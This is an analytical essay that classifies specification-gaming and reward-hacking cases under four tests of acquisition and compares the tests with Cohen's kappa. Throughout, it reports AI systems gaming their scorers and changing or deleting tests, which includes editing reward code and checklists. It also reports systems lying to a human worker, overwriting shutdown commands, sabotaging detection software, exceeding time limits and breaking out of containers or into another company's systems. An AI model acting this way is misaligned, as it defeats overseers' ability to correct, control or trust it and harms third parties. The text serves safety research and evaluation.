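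The robot need not have understood that a person was watching. Training could have produced the pose simply because people preferred clips that contained it, although Krakovna and colleagues write that the robot learned to fool the human evaluator. The influence was also narrow, since it helped only with tasks that a person judged from that camera angle, and the robot gained nothing else it could use.

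### The repair program that deleted the answers

The clearest classic example of a changed scorer comes from GenProg, an evolutionary program-repair system in which one candidate deleted the target files and output nothing. The scoring code read these files along with the candidate's output, but they were part of the scorer because they set the standard the candidate had to meet and contained no information about how it performed. Deleting them therefore changed which outputs earned which scores. If someone had restored the files and scored the same empty output again, the candidate would have failed. Because the scorer had changed, the other candidates also received perfect scores, as Lehman and colleagues report, whereas a misleading output would have helped only the program that produced it.

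Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, lists other tricks by GenProg, which he helped to develop, and they show that the same system can get different results under this test. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had GenProg repair a sorting program, their tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In a web server with a security flaw in one function, it removed the function. The scorer measured both results accurately and applied its rule as written, so GenProg earned its score through the task, not by influencing the scorer.

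A case involving the programming language PHP is harder to classify. Two pieces of testing software encoded a program's exit status differently, so the tests recorded a crash as a pass, and GenProg made the program crash every time. Recording the crashes correctly would have lowered the score, but the mismatch existed before GenProg exploited it. The programs scored highly because the reward channel was faulty, without gaining influence over it.

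An agent can also disrupt its scorer without gaining any reward. Weimer mentions candidate programs that used up memory in an endless loop, after which the operating system sometimes shut down GenProg itself. The loop disrupted the scoring process, but GenProg could not award points once it was shut down. Such a case shows that the agent could interfere with the reward channel, but not that it could use the channel to raise its reward, and the two are worth recording separately.

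Other classifications do not correspond exactly to these grades. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels: surface features of an answer, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, and the environment. The evaluator level includes exploiting a judge's blind spots, which can leave the judge unchanged. The environment level includes both camera-angle hacks and rewritten tests, so the simulated hand and GenProg's deletion would share a category. The four levels are more useful for finding the weak point in a training system than for deciding what an agent changed.

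Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, separate reward tampering from wireheading, which they define as an agent's attempts to modify how it processes or perceives its own reward, whereas Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" for tampering with the reward function or its output. Shihab and colleagues' detectors are more helpful here than their labels. One monitors the reward signal with cryptographic checksums, which reveal any change to a file. A checksum on the target files would have exposed GenProg's deletion of them immediately, but a checksum on the scoring code could not have exposed the hand in front of the camera.

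### From flattery to rewriting the reward

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which tested whether a language model that learns mild forms of gaming will go on to tamper with its reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious gaming. At first it could earn reward by flattering the user or agreeing with their political views, and later by editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the final task, which they used only for testing, the model could read and overwrite the code that calculated its reward.

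The tasks in the series progress through all three grades of influence over reward. Flattery earns reward through the task itself, the false checklist changes what the evaluator sees, and overwriting the code changes how the reward is calculated. After training on the earlier tasks, the model overwrote its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent. In seven of those trials, it also edited the tests that would have revealed the change. A comparison model without this training never overwrote its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to flatter reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

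The comparison is good evidence that the series of tasks caused the tampering. It is weaker evidence of how often tampering happens elsewhere, because Denison and colleagues made every task easy to game and left the reward code accessible. Even then, the model almost never tampered with it.

Results from 2025 make the low rate look dated. That June, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scoring in about 30 percent of its runs on one set of research engineering tasks. Nobody had trained o3 on a curriculum of cheating for the study. In one case the model altered the timer that measured its program's speed. This changed the view, because the scorer then applied its normal rule to a false time. On a broader set of tasks the rate was below 1 percent. METR suggested that the rates differed because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research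 engineering tasks.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic knew to be vulnerable. The model learned, for example, to end a test early with a code that signals success. When later asked to work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the software in 12 percent of runs. Denison's model changed the score of a single task, but weaker detection software could affect how people score other models and later tasks. Because the documents described the cheating, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover it alone.

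Uuk and colleagues had three of their team independently rate the validity of 19 studies of properties that could lead to a loss of control. They judged reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. Two independent studies had consistent findings, and the evidence included simple gaming that generalised to direct reward tampering and persisted despite standard countermeasures. But base rates were low, and it was unconfirmed whether the behaviour would emerge under natural conditions. The evidence only covers models up to mid-2025, so it doesn't show what newer models do.

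Wang and colleagues suggest that training on harmless-looking shortcuts teaches a model to treat its evaluator as an object separate from the task. If so, training against one trick at a time would not help much, because the model would look for another weakness in the evaluator. This is a plausible reading of the experiments, but the training could also make a model more likely to cheat in general without teaching it anything specific about evaluators.

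### Knowing how the scorer works

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

An agent that has only read the scoring code has gained information about the scorer but no influence over it. In a causal diagram, the information is a dotted arrow into the agent's decision, while influence would be a solid arrow from the decision to the scorer or its input. Because the agent has changed neither the scorer nor its input, replacing the scorer with a clean copy would not change the score of any outcome.

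The information can still matter a lot, because it shows the agent which changes would increase its reward. METR's explanation of o3's behaviour in 2025 fits this, although tasks with visible scoring code may also differ from other tasks in ways that encourage gaming. An agent that knows the scoring rule can use it to do the task well, to game the task or to tamper with the scorer. The information should therefore be recorded as something the agent acquired, with a note on what access it gives, but the reward-channel test should be applied only once there is an actual change.

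The way an agent obtains the information may also be more serious than anything it does to its score. Everitt and colleagues note that some of their proposed designs remove the incentive to tamper but leave an incentive to learn more about what the user wants, which could become a problem if, for example, the agent forcefully interrogated the user. In the Hugging Face case, the agents gained access to another company's systems. That access counts as a resource even if they wanted it only to understand a scorer.

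### Would an agent gather resources to protect its reward?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that influence over a reward might also lead an agent to acquire other things. They imagine a box with a screen that shows how well things are going in the world as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent could conclude that its reward depends on the number on the screen, or on whatever number the camera sees. Both theories fit all its experience until something comes between the camera and the screen.

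"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take over the provision of its reward and then compete with people for the resources to keep control of it. The argument rests on six assumptions, most of which the paper describes as contestable or avoidable.

The argument about advanced agents assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does. Otherwise, it might never consider the theory about the camera. Much known gaming involved no such hypotheses. GenProg, for example, kept whatever random changes scored well. This does not refute the argument, but it means that GenProg's deletion provides little support for it.

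The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty and recognize when learning something is worth the resources it takes. Trained systems often fail to do this, and a system that plans only one step ahead has no reason to run an experiment whose benefits come later. However, developers have commercial reasons to make this assumption true, because they want systems that investigate and plan well.

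The most disputed assumption is that the agent has no strong bias towards the theory its designers intended. Past rewards are no evidence for that theory over the other, because both fit them equally well. But training might make the intended theory much easier to learn, or give the agent goals that involve neither the screen nor the camera. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes an agent's habits during training without necessarily becoming what the agent wants. An agent trained to make people healthy might then not care about the number.

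A related objection is that whether an agent gains from changing its reward function depends on its design. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that judge every imagined future by their current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by planning to install a more generous function, because its current one would give that future no extra credit. But if the agent expects its later self to follow a changed function, it may try to preserve the current one. In the grid world, this version avoids the user and gathers rocks. A version that plans as if its current function would guide all its later actions passes the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. Neither design solves the separate problem of misleading observations, for which Everitt and colleagues propose basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world.

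Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also assume that the agent loses little by testing the two theories. In their example, it could hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera and see what reward arrives. But designers can increase that loss. If any obstruction of the camera led to a long shutdown, a cautious agent might prefer to remain uncertain, unless it could learn the answer without triggering the shutdown.

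Another assumption is that an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably intervene in its reward, unless a theoretical argument rules it out. The lack of such an argument is weak evidence about any particular system, and a program in a sealed simulation may have no action that reaches its scorer. Krakovna and colleagues accept this limit for sandboxed simulations but not for agents acting in the real world, where every reward function is on a computer or in someone's head. The Hugging Face incident shows that designers can be wrong about what a sandboxed agent can reach.

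The final assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents if winning is possible. This matters because an agent that has secured the maximum reward can still increase its chance of keeping it by acquiring more energy, stronger defences and control over anyone who might restore the original arrangement. People need some of the same resources, so the agent could end up competing with them. Even if it could win, it might have little reason to start such a contest, depending on how long it expects to go on collecting reward.

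A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a tampered scorer pays 1 point per step, and after each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone repairs it, after which the agent earns nothing. Over T steps, the expected total is

(1 − 0.999^T)/0.001.

For a task of 100 steps, the total without protection is about 95 points. Perfect protection would raise it to 100, a gain of about 5 percent, which would hardly justify a difficult struggle for resources. For an agent that cares about 100,000 steps, perfect protection would raise the total from about 1,000 points to 100,000. The argument is therefore much stronger for agents that plan over long periods than for agents that care only about their present task. Tampering itself is just as attractive in a short task, because the agent receives most of the reward before anyone repairs the scorer.

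### What a high score is good for

Influence over the reward arguably fails the general-usefulness test, even when it is complete, because it serves only the goal of obtaining reward. An agent that wanted to travel, build houses or cure diseases would gain nothing directly from a larger number in its reward register. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument is compatible with this view. It concerns resources that an agent would gather to protect its reward, which would be useful for many goals, but an agent can tamper with its score without gathering any of them.

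The view holds only if nothing else depends on the score. Everitt and colleagues explicitly assume this under the name privacy, meaning that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. They note that without privacy, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. More commonly, people use scores to decide which model to release, which version to copy and which behaviour to reinforce. The score then affects what the system can do later by influencing a developer's decision.

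Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has extended the discussion beyond reward in its 2026 work on fitness-seeking systems, which are AI systems that aim at whatever causes training or selection to favour them. Such a system could aim for a high reward, but it could also aim to have developers keep it, copy it or deploy it more widely. It would then value a high score because of its effect on those decisions, and obvious tampering would defeat its purpose if developers discarded the system as a result. A system that wanted only the reward on its present task would have less reason to hide its tampering.

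The usefulness of a gain in the reward channel therefore depends on who or what else uses the score. The simulated hand's score guided further training of the same hand. GenProg's scores determined which programs produced offspring, so the deletion affected the next generation as well as the score. A model that inflates its results on a test used to decide its release may gain access to millions of users. The same small edit to the scorer could be far more useful to a system whose future depends on the score.

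## How thirteen known cases fare under the four tests

Each of the four tests can be read in more than one way, so two evaluators can reach different verdicts on a case even if they agree on what happened. To compare the tests, we need one reading of each and one baseline.

The baseline here is the intended solution, such as a finished boat race, a legal game of chess or a continued game of Tetris. The task boundary includes only what the designers gave the agent to work with, such as the game's controls or the two hours allowed for an experiment. Any gain belongs to the individual program or organism that acted.

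In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) use a similar baseline to measure power-seeking. They put seven language models in charge of a sandboxed Linux machine, defined the minimum resources and permissions for each task, and had another language model judge whether a model had exceeded them. They revised the judge's instructions because it flagged too much at first, but people still rejected 11 of the 51 cases it flagged. The intended solution is more lenient than a strict minimum, because a competent administrator often uses a little more than a task requires, but people can disagree about the intended solution in the same way.

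A case passes the general-usefulness test if the agent gained something that would help with more than half the goals people might plausibly give it in that environment. Energy useful only inside a simulation counts, and so does learning about access the agent already had. A case passes the persistence test if a change outside the agent remains after the agent stops acting, even if someone could reverse it or the next reset will erase it.

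A case passes the other-agents test if anyone else can achieve less than they could under the intended solution. Designers and evaluators count if they become less able to notice, correct or stop what the system does. A case passes the reward-channel test if the agent changed the scorer or the scorer's input, but not if it only learned how the scorer works.

### The verdicts

| Case | Useful for many goals? | Lasting change? | Others can achieve less? | Influence over reward? |
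|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | No: only points | No: targets reappear | No: a racing boat is a rival too | No: it hit real targets |
| Evolved radio circuit | No: only a borrowed signal | No: surroundings unchanged | No: the computers lost nothing | No: the sampling was always brief |
| Tetris pause | No: playing on offers more | Yes: the game stays frozen | No: there is no opponent | No: the scorer is unchanged |
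| Offspring-eating organisms | Yes: saved effort | Depends: foragers leave children too | Yes: eaten children lose everything | No: there is no separate scorer |
| o1-preview container | Yes: access to the host | No: one brief use | No: OpenAI's systems stayed secure | No: the hidden text was genuine |
| Moved table | No: no new ability | Yes: the table stays there | No: nobody else is involved | No: the block did reach the target |
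| The AI Scientist's time limit | Yes: computing time | Yes: the edit stays in the file | Depends: was anyone waiting for the machine? | Depends: is the limit part of the scorer? |
| Memory-exhausting program | No: it only wins matches | Yes: the opponent stays crashed | Yes: the opponent cannot play on | No: the forfeit was real |
| Removed ramps | No: the hiders lose the ramp too | Yes: the ramp stays outside | Yes: the seekers lose a tool | No: the hiders really were hidden |
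| Chess study | No: it only wins the game | Yes: the game stays altered | Yes: the opponent loses a fair game | Depends: is the board record part of the scorer? |
| Simulated grasp | No: it helps only with this judge | Yes: the learned reward still favours the pose | Yes: the judge cannot see the gap | Yes: the hand blocks the view |
| GenProg | No: every candidate scores the same | Yes: the files stay deleted | Yes: scores no longer rank candidates | Yes: the files set the standard |
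| Hugging Face incident | Yes: access to a company's systems | Depends: what access or changes remained? | Yes: the company could not keep the agents out | No: knowledge without influence |

All 52 verdicts come from applying the definitions, although OpenAI itself compared o1-preview's use of the host to power-seeking. The evidence is thinnest for the Tetris pause, the organisms and the moved table, which *Specification Gaming Examples* describes in one sentence each.

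The radio circuit and the simulated hand both earned scores that a better measurement would have lowered. The circuit did not cause the weakness it exploited, because the two-millisecond sample was already too short when evolution began, whereas the hand created a blind spot by moving in front of the object.

According to Azarm and colleagues' summary of the chess study, losing models manipulated the game and disabled their opponent to force a win. If so, the models took away the opponent's chance to play on and probably its victory.

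It is less clear whether the chess models influenced their reward channel. They changed the state of the task if the computer's record of the board is the game itself, but they changed what the scorer saw if the game consists of the players' moves and the record only reports them. The AI Scientist's time limit raises a similar question. A run that exceeds the limit counts as a failure, so restoring the old limit would change the result, but changing the limit counts as changing the scorer only if timekeeping is part of scoring.

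No case clearly passes all four tests. The AI Scientist time-limit case would pass all four if the answers to its two open questions were both yes. CoastRunners and the radio circuit pass none, although both are standard examples of specification gaming.

### Useful gains and lasting changes

The o1-preview container is the clearest example of a useful gain that did not last. The model took no steps to expand the access it had found. A stopped copy of the container it started may have remained on the host, but that copy gave the model no further benefit.

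*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) treats the same episode as a clear case of reward hacking and says the model had essentially escaped its testing environment, though apparently onto an isolated network. The paper also describes the model's only aim, finding the text, as fortunate. This is a good reason to count brief access as a gain, because an agent with a different aim could have left just as little behind.

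That retelling differs from OpenAI's account on a point that affects the persistence verdict. In it, the model started the container that ran the challenge, whereas OpenAI reported that the model started a modified copy that displayed the answer. A running challenge would have been a more lasting change than a container that displays one piece of text. The verdict in the table follows OpenAI's account because OpenAI observed the episode.

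The moved table is the clearest case of a lasting change that is useless to the agent, because the arm could do nothing new after moving it.

A lasting change can involve a resource without being a gain. Lu and colleagues report that in one run the AI Scientist edited its code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model it was training, at every update step. The files took up nearly a terabyte. Storage is a resource, and the files would have stayed until someone deleted them, but the system had used up storage without gaining any that it could use for something else. In the run where the system relaunched itself, the number of processes grew until a person had to intervene. An evaluator who saw only a full disk or a busy processor could mistake this waste for acquisition.

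### Harm and influence without a useful gain

The removed ramps show harm to others without a general gain. The hiders pushed the ramps where neither team could reach them, so the seekers lost their way over the walls. The hiders did not acquire the ramps, and strictly speaking their own options also shrank. They gained a better chance of staying hidden, which helped with the one goal the game had given them.

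The memory-exhausting program follows the same pattern, since the crash it caused won matches but had no other value to the winner. By contrast, o1-preview gained access to the host without making anyone else worse off.

In the simulated grasp case, the agent gained influence over its reward and nothing else. It also affected the person judging the clips, who could no longer see what she needed to see. As the tests are read here, these two effects overlap whenever a person does the scoring, because an agent that distorts her view also makes her less able to notice what it is doing.

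FunSearch, a more recent system built by Google DeepMind, behaved much like GenProg. It has a language model write programs and scores them automatically. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch worked out where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed that answer to make it easier to match. This altered the standard a program had to meet, but his account gives no sign that FunSearch gained anything else.

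Azarm and colleagues score specification gaming separately from power-seeking. In one run they classed as specification gaming, GPT-5.2 spent 15 turns trying to set up a server for storing code, then deleted the test script. GPT-5.2 averaged 8.4 percent for specification gaming and 2 percent for power-seeking. The separation makes sense if power means resources, but it is harder to defend if power includes control, because a system that deletes its tests controls what its evaluators can find out.

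The Hugging Face agents gained a resource but no influence over a scorer, the reverse of the simulated hand. In Azarm and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini read a test file to learn what the tests would accept, then used what it learned to build a fake database program that gave the expected answers. Grok-4 Fast never opened the test files and had the lowest specification-gaming score of the seven models, although it also tended to give up early on hard tasks.

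### Which tests detect resources, options and control

The general-usefulness test detects resources, and all four cases that pass it involve one: energy saved by not foraging, access to the host, computing time, and access to a company's systems. But the agent must end up with more of the resource. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg candidates that slept forever because sleeping did not count towards a limit on processor use. They evaded the limit without gaining processor time, whereas the AI Scientist tried to raise its limit to run for longer.

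None of the four tests, used as a yes-or-no question, reliably detects an option the agent gains. A single new option rarely helps with more than half of all goals. The numbers behind the tests are more sensitive. For example, POWER is higher for a paused Tetris game than for a lost one. Anyone looking for options should therefore report the change in POWER, or in the value of particular goals, along with the yes-or-no answer. The other-agents test does detect options that others have lost, such as a seeker's route over a wall.

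Two tests detect control. The reward-channel test detects control over the scorer, and the other-agents test detects control over any other person or program that ends up worse off. Both can miss control that causes no obvious loss. In a safety evaluation of GPT-4 that Dharna and colleagues recount, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment. A researcher had suggested hiring someone and passed on the messages, but the model came up with the lie itself. The model influenced what the worker did, but the only loss we can identify for the worker is the chance to decide with accurate information.

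Passing the persistence test does not by itself show that an agent acquired resources, options or control. Eight of the thirteen cases pass, but the agent clearly gained a resource in only one of them, the AI Scientist's edit. Azarm and colleagues found a similar imbalance, with average scores of 2.38 percent for unauthorised changes to the environment and 0.87 percent for acquiring resources, though this is only a loose parallel because their categories differ from the four tests.

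### Measuring agreement between two tests

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two tests give the same verdict. But two tests that gave their verdicts at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses it to compare people with language models that label reward hacks. The formula is

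κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement we would expect by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance gives a negative number.

Usefulness and persistence are a natural pair to compare, because both seem to belong to the ordinary idea of acquiring something. The first step is to decide how to count "depends". *Hippo* (2026), which compares a language model's labels with human ones, leaves out an inconclusive case before making the comparison. Doing the same here removes the organisms and the Hugging Face incident, which leaves eleven cases:

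| | Lasting | Not lasting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Not useful | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The tests agree on three cases: the AI Scientist, which passes both, and CoastRunners and the radio circuit, which fail both. Raw agreement is therefore 3/11, or 27 percent. The expected agreement is

P_e = (2/11 × 8/11) + (9/11 × 3/11) = 43/121 ≈ 0.36,

and since 3/11 is the same as 33/121,

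κ = (33/121 − 43/121)/(1 − 43/121) = −10/78 ≈ −0.13.

The two tests agree slightly less often than chance would predict. The value of κ varies with how we count the two omitted "depends" cases, but it stays negative. If both count as lasting, raw agreement is 5/13 and κ is −0.02. If neither does, raw agreement is 3/13 and κ is −0.41.

Changing a single verdict can reverse the sign of κ, however. If we counted o1-preview's container as a lasting change, the tests would agree on four of the eleven cases and κ would be 0.09. We can safely conclude that neither test can replace the other in this table, but not that they tend to give opposite verdicts.

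The same calculation for all six pairs, again leaving out any case with a "depends" on either side, gives the following.

| Pair of tests | Cases | Same verdict | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and persistence | 11 | 3 | −0.13 |
| Usefulness and other agents | 12 | 6 | 0.08 |
| Usefulness and reward channel | 11 | 6 | −0.28 |
| Persistence and other agents | 10 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Persistence and reward channel | 9 | 5 | 0.25 |
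| Other agents and reward channel | 11 | 7 | 0.31 |

The persistence and harm-to-others tests agree most, because most of the harms here are lasting, such as crashed opponents, missing ramps and deleted files. The usefulness test agrees poorly with every other test. An evaluator who has already judged harm therefore learns more by adding the usefulness test than the persistence test.

Usefulness and the reward channel have the lowest κ, even though they agree on more than half of their cases. All six agreements are cases that fail both tests. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when one label is common. *AVCORP* (2026) reports an extreme example in which a judge and an annotator gave the same label in 199 of 200 judgments, yet κ was 0 because chance agreement was just as high. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, found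 a κ of −0.02 between human annotators and the Gemini-3-Flash model on whether an agent had exhausted its resources. It attributes such values mainly to the rarity of violations.

AVCORP also reports PABAK, which for two labels is 2P_o − 1. It is 0.09 for usefulness and the reward channel, and −0.45 for usefulness and persistence. PABAK only rescales raw agreement, so it lacks the correction for chance that is the reason to calculate κ. Publishing the counts is better, because readers can calculate both κ and PABAK from them.

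Without those counts, values of κ from different studies are hard to compare. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents take shortcuts planted in machine learning tasks, used two language models as judges. On one type of task, the judges agreed in 86.4 percent of runs, with a κ of 0.52. In the study of transmissible reward hacking, GPT-5.5 agreed with a human annotator in 87.3 percent of episodes, but κ was 0.70.

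We chose the thirteen cases because they contrast with one another, so these figures describe the table, not specification gaming in general. Adding 89 cases that, like CoastRunners, fail both the usefulness and persistence tests would raise raw agreement between the two tests from 27 to 92 percent and κ from −0.13 to 0.17, even though the tests would still disagree on the same cases as before.

κ also doesn't measure here whether two people applying the same test would agree. That would require a second person to fill in the table independently. Even a large set of labels can give a misleading measure of agreement. In Azarm and colleagues' counts, their judge matches the human labels in 2,789 of 2,800 cases, which gives a κ of 0.88. But people checked only a sample of the 2,749 cases that the judge labeled benign, and the researchers assumed that the rest were benign too.

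### Changing the baseline and the boundary

Two choices behind the table remain to be checked. One is the baseline, which we can change from the intended solution to doing nothing. The other is the task boundary, which we can widen to the whole computer system, so that everything on the machines running the task counts as something the agent may use or affect. Changing one at a time alters these verdicts and leaves the other 42 as they were:

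| Case and test | Original verdict | Baseline: doing nothing | Boundary: whole computer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners, other agents | No | Yes | No |
| Tetris pause, usefulness | No | Depends | No |
| o1-preview container, usefulness | Yes | Yes | No |
| The AI Scientist, usefulness | Yes | Yes | No |
| The AI Scientist, reward channel | Depends | Depends | No |
| Memory-exhausting program, other agents | Yes | Yes | No |
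| Removed ramps, other agents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess study, other agents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess study, reward channel | Depends | Depends | No |
| GenProg, reward channel | Yes | Yes | No |

Changing the baseline from the intended solution to doing nothing affects only two verdicts. A boat that never leaves the start line doesn't hit anyone, so the collisions OpenAI described now count as losses to the other boats. They didn't count under the intended solution because a boat that races properly also gets in its rivals' way. The Tetris program would have lost if it had done nothing, so the pause now preserves one more outcome, which puts it exactly at the threshold of half of goals.

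The table understates how much the choice of baseline matters, because it contains only cases of gaming. Honest behaviour fares much worse under the new baseline, because even an AI Scientist that keeps to its limit gains up to two hours of computing time compared with one that does nothing.

Widening the boundary has a much larger effect, changing six verdicts from yes to no and two from open to no. If the host is part of the task, o1-preview was entitled to use it. If the whole machine belongs to the AI Scientist, a four-hour run is as legitimate as a two-hour one. An opponent's memory, a flaw in the simulated walls and the files that store a chess game all become legitimate targets, which turns these contests into tests of how well each side withstands hacking. GenProg's target files become part of the task, so deleting them no longer counts as changing the scorer.

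The persistence verdicts don't change, because a file stays deleted whether or not the program was allowed to delete it. The radio circuit acquired nothing, so it fails all four tests wherever we draw the boundary. The verdicts on the Hugging Face incident also stay the same, because another company's systems lie outside even the wider boundary.

The time limit in the AI Scientist case counts against the wider boundary, because even a weakly enforced limit is evidence of what the researchers wanted. Someone could argue that software that doesn't enforce a limit leaves the agent free to exceed it. Dharna and colleagues describe the AI Scientist's surroundings as a controlled sandbox, but Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the code had "minimal direct sandboxing". The GenProg result is a stronger reason to reject the wider boundary in general, because that boundary would make deleting the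 correct answers part of the job, which the designers didn't intend.

The wider boundary also raises κ between the usefulness and persistence tests from −0.13 to exactly 0, although they still agree on only three of eleven cases. Among those three, o1-preview's container replaces the AI Scientist. κ is 0 because none of the eleven cases now passes the usefulness test, and when one test gives every case the same label, observed agreement always equals the agreement expected by chance.

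## Combining the tests into one classification

The table lists four verdicts for each of the thirteen cases, but people who collect such cases often want a single verdict on whether the system acquired something. An evaluator could count a case as acquisition if it passes any of the four tests, count it only if it passes all four, or report a separate label for each test with no overall verdict.

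### Three rules applied to the table

| Rule | Cases counted, out of 13 | Wrongly included | Wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test | 11 | Moved table | GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker (not one of the 13) |
| All tests | 0, or 1 at most | The AI Scientist's time limit, if it passes | Hugging Face incident |
| Separate labels | Useful gain 4, lasting change 8, loss to others 7, influence over reward 2 | GenProg, if a reader adds up the labels | o1-preview, as a case of control |

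The "any test" rule excludes only CoastRunners and the radio circuit. The five open verdicts don't affect this result, because each of those cases clearly passes another test. The rule includes the moved table, although that lasting change gave the arm nothing. It doesn't wrongly exclude any of the thirteen cases, but it could miss GPT-4's influence over the TaskRabbit worker. The solved puzzle had one narrow use, nothing lasting changed, and the worker lost little.

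Only the AI Scientist's time-limit case could pass all four tests, if someone was waiting for the machine and the limit was part of the scorer. Neither fact affects whether the system gained computing time. It would also be odd to count a two-hour extension that the researchers easily spotted as the only acquisition on record, but not a break-in at another company.

Separate labels sort the thirteen cases into eight patterns. The Tetris pause and the moved table share a pattern, for example, because both have only the "lasting change" label. Treating the number of labels as a score leads to mistakes. GenProg has three labels and o1-preview has one, but the GenProg candidate that deleted the files gained nothing that its rivals didn't also get. The labels can also miss control over a process. o1-preview could decide which containers ran on the host, but no label records this because nobody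 lost anything and the scorer didn't change.

A compromise, such as requiring a case to pass two tests, doesn't solve the problem. That rule would count eight cases, including GenProg and the removed ramps but not o1-preview. Uuk and colleagues declined to combine their eight properties relevant to loss of control into one estimate because no validated model specifies how they fit together. No such model exists for the four tests either, so separate labels are the best default. An evaluator who needs a single answer should first state the question, because the count depends on it. Four of the thirteen cases involve a resource, and two involve clear influence over a scorer.

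### Means and by-products

None of these rules depends on how a gain came about or whether anyone allowed it. An evaluator can add conditions that do, such as requiring that the gain was a means to the reward rather than a by-product. A gain is a means if the system would have received less reward without it, with everything else unchanged.

This condition excludes none of the eleven cases that pass at least one test. It would exclude a program that deleted a log file to hide a failed test and happened to free some disk space. It also changes one verdict in the GenProg case. The developers could no longer rank GenProg's candidates, but the candidate that deleted the files would have received its perfect score even if all the others had failed. The deletion was therefore a means, but the developers' loss was a by-product.

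The best evidence of whether a gain was a means to finishing the task is a second run without the gain. Researchers could let the AI Scientist raise its time limit but still stop every experiment after two hours. If an experiment then failed, the extra time was a means to finishing it. A second run is easy in a simulator, but nobody can repeat the Hugging Face incident, so investigators have to reconstruct the role of each step from logs.

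### More than the task required

A second condition is that the gain exceeded what the task required. Comparing the gain with the table's baseline, the intended solution, already mostly tests for this, so the condition matters mainly when no ordinary solution exists.

The o1-preview case is the clearest example of how the classification can depend on what the task was. The container the model was supposed to attack had failed to start, so it may have had no way to get the hidden text except through the host. If the task was to retrieve the text, the model took only what it needed and the case doesn't count as acquisition, but it does count if the task was to break into that particular container. The Tetris pause and the chess study are similarly doubtful because a losing player may have no legal way to avoid defeat.

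Finding one solution that needs less proves that a gain was more than the task required, but failing to find one proves little. It also helps to offer the system a legitimate alternative. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, a model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the share of runs with an invented answer fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, for which it fell to 7 percent. A similar offer worked less well in programming tasks with a faulty test.

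That the task did not require the gain is a poor requirement for acquisition, because a badly chosen objective can require very harmful steps. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has to fetch coffee. Its plan includes getting beans, operating the machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. If someone does try, the task requires resistance, so the condition would exclude the behaviour that worries safety researchers. It is better to record whether the task required a gain than to exclude the gain for that reason.

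### More than the agent was permitted

A third condition is that the agent gained more than it was permitted to. Every specification-gaming case goes beyond what the designer would approve, so the condition needs a narrower standard. A workable one is that the gain exceeded a limit that someone stated, built into the system or set through the rules of a contest.

By that standard, five cases remain fairly clear: the AI Scientist's time limit, the Hugging Face incident, and the three contests in which the winner went beyond permitted competition. The Tetris program pressed an ordinary button, and the rules of Yaeger's simulation let parents eat their children. OpenAI considered o1-preview's troubleshooting to be expected behavior for its models. There is no record of a stated limit for the moved table, the simulated hand or GenProg.

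Written instructions, access settings and contest rules are the main evidence. Behaviour that continues despite an explicit ban provides stronger evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models solving maths problems were told partway through to let themselves be shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command even when their instructions explicitly forbade it.

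Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran all eight settings with and without a ban on the relevant exploit. The ban almost eliminated gaming in the sales setting but reduced it only slightly in the two programming settings. A model that games only without the ban may have treated the exploit as allowed, or it may follow explicit instructions better than unstated ones. Gaming despite the ban clearly exceeds the model's permission. Bans are harder to use outside experiments because developers rarely know every possible exploit in advance.

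### What the agent aimed at

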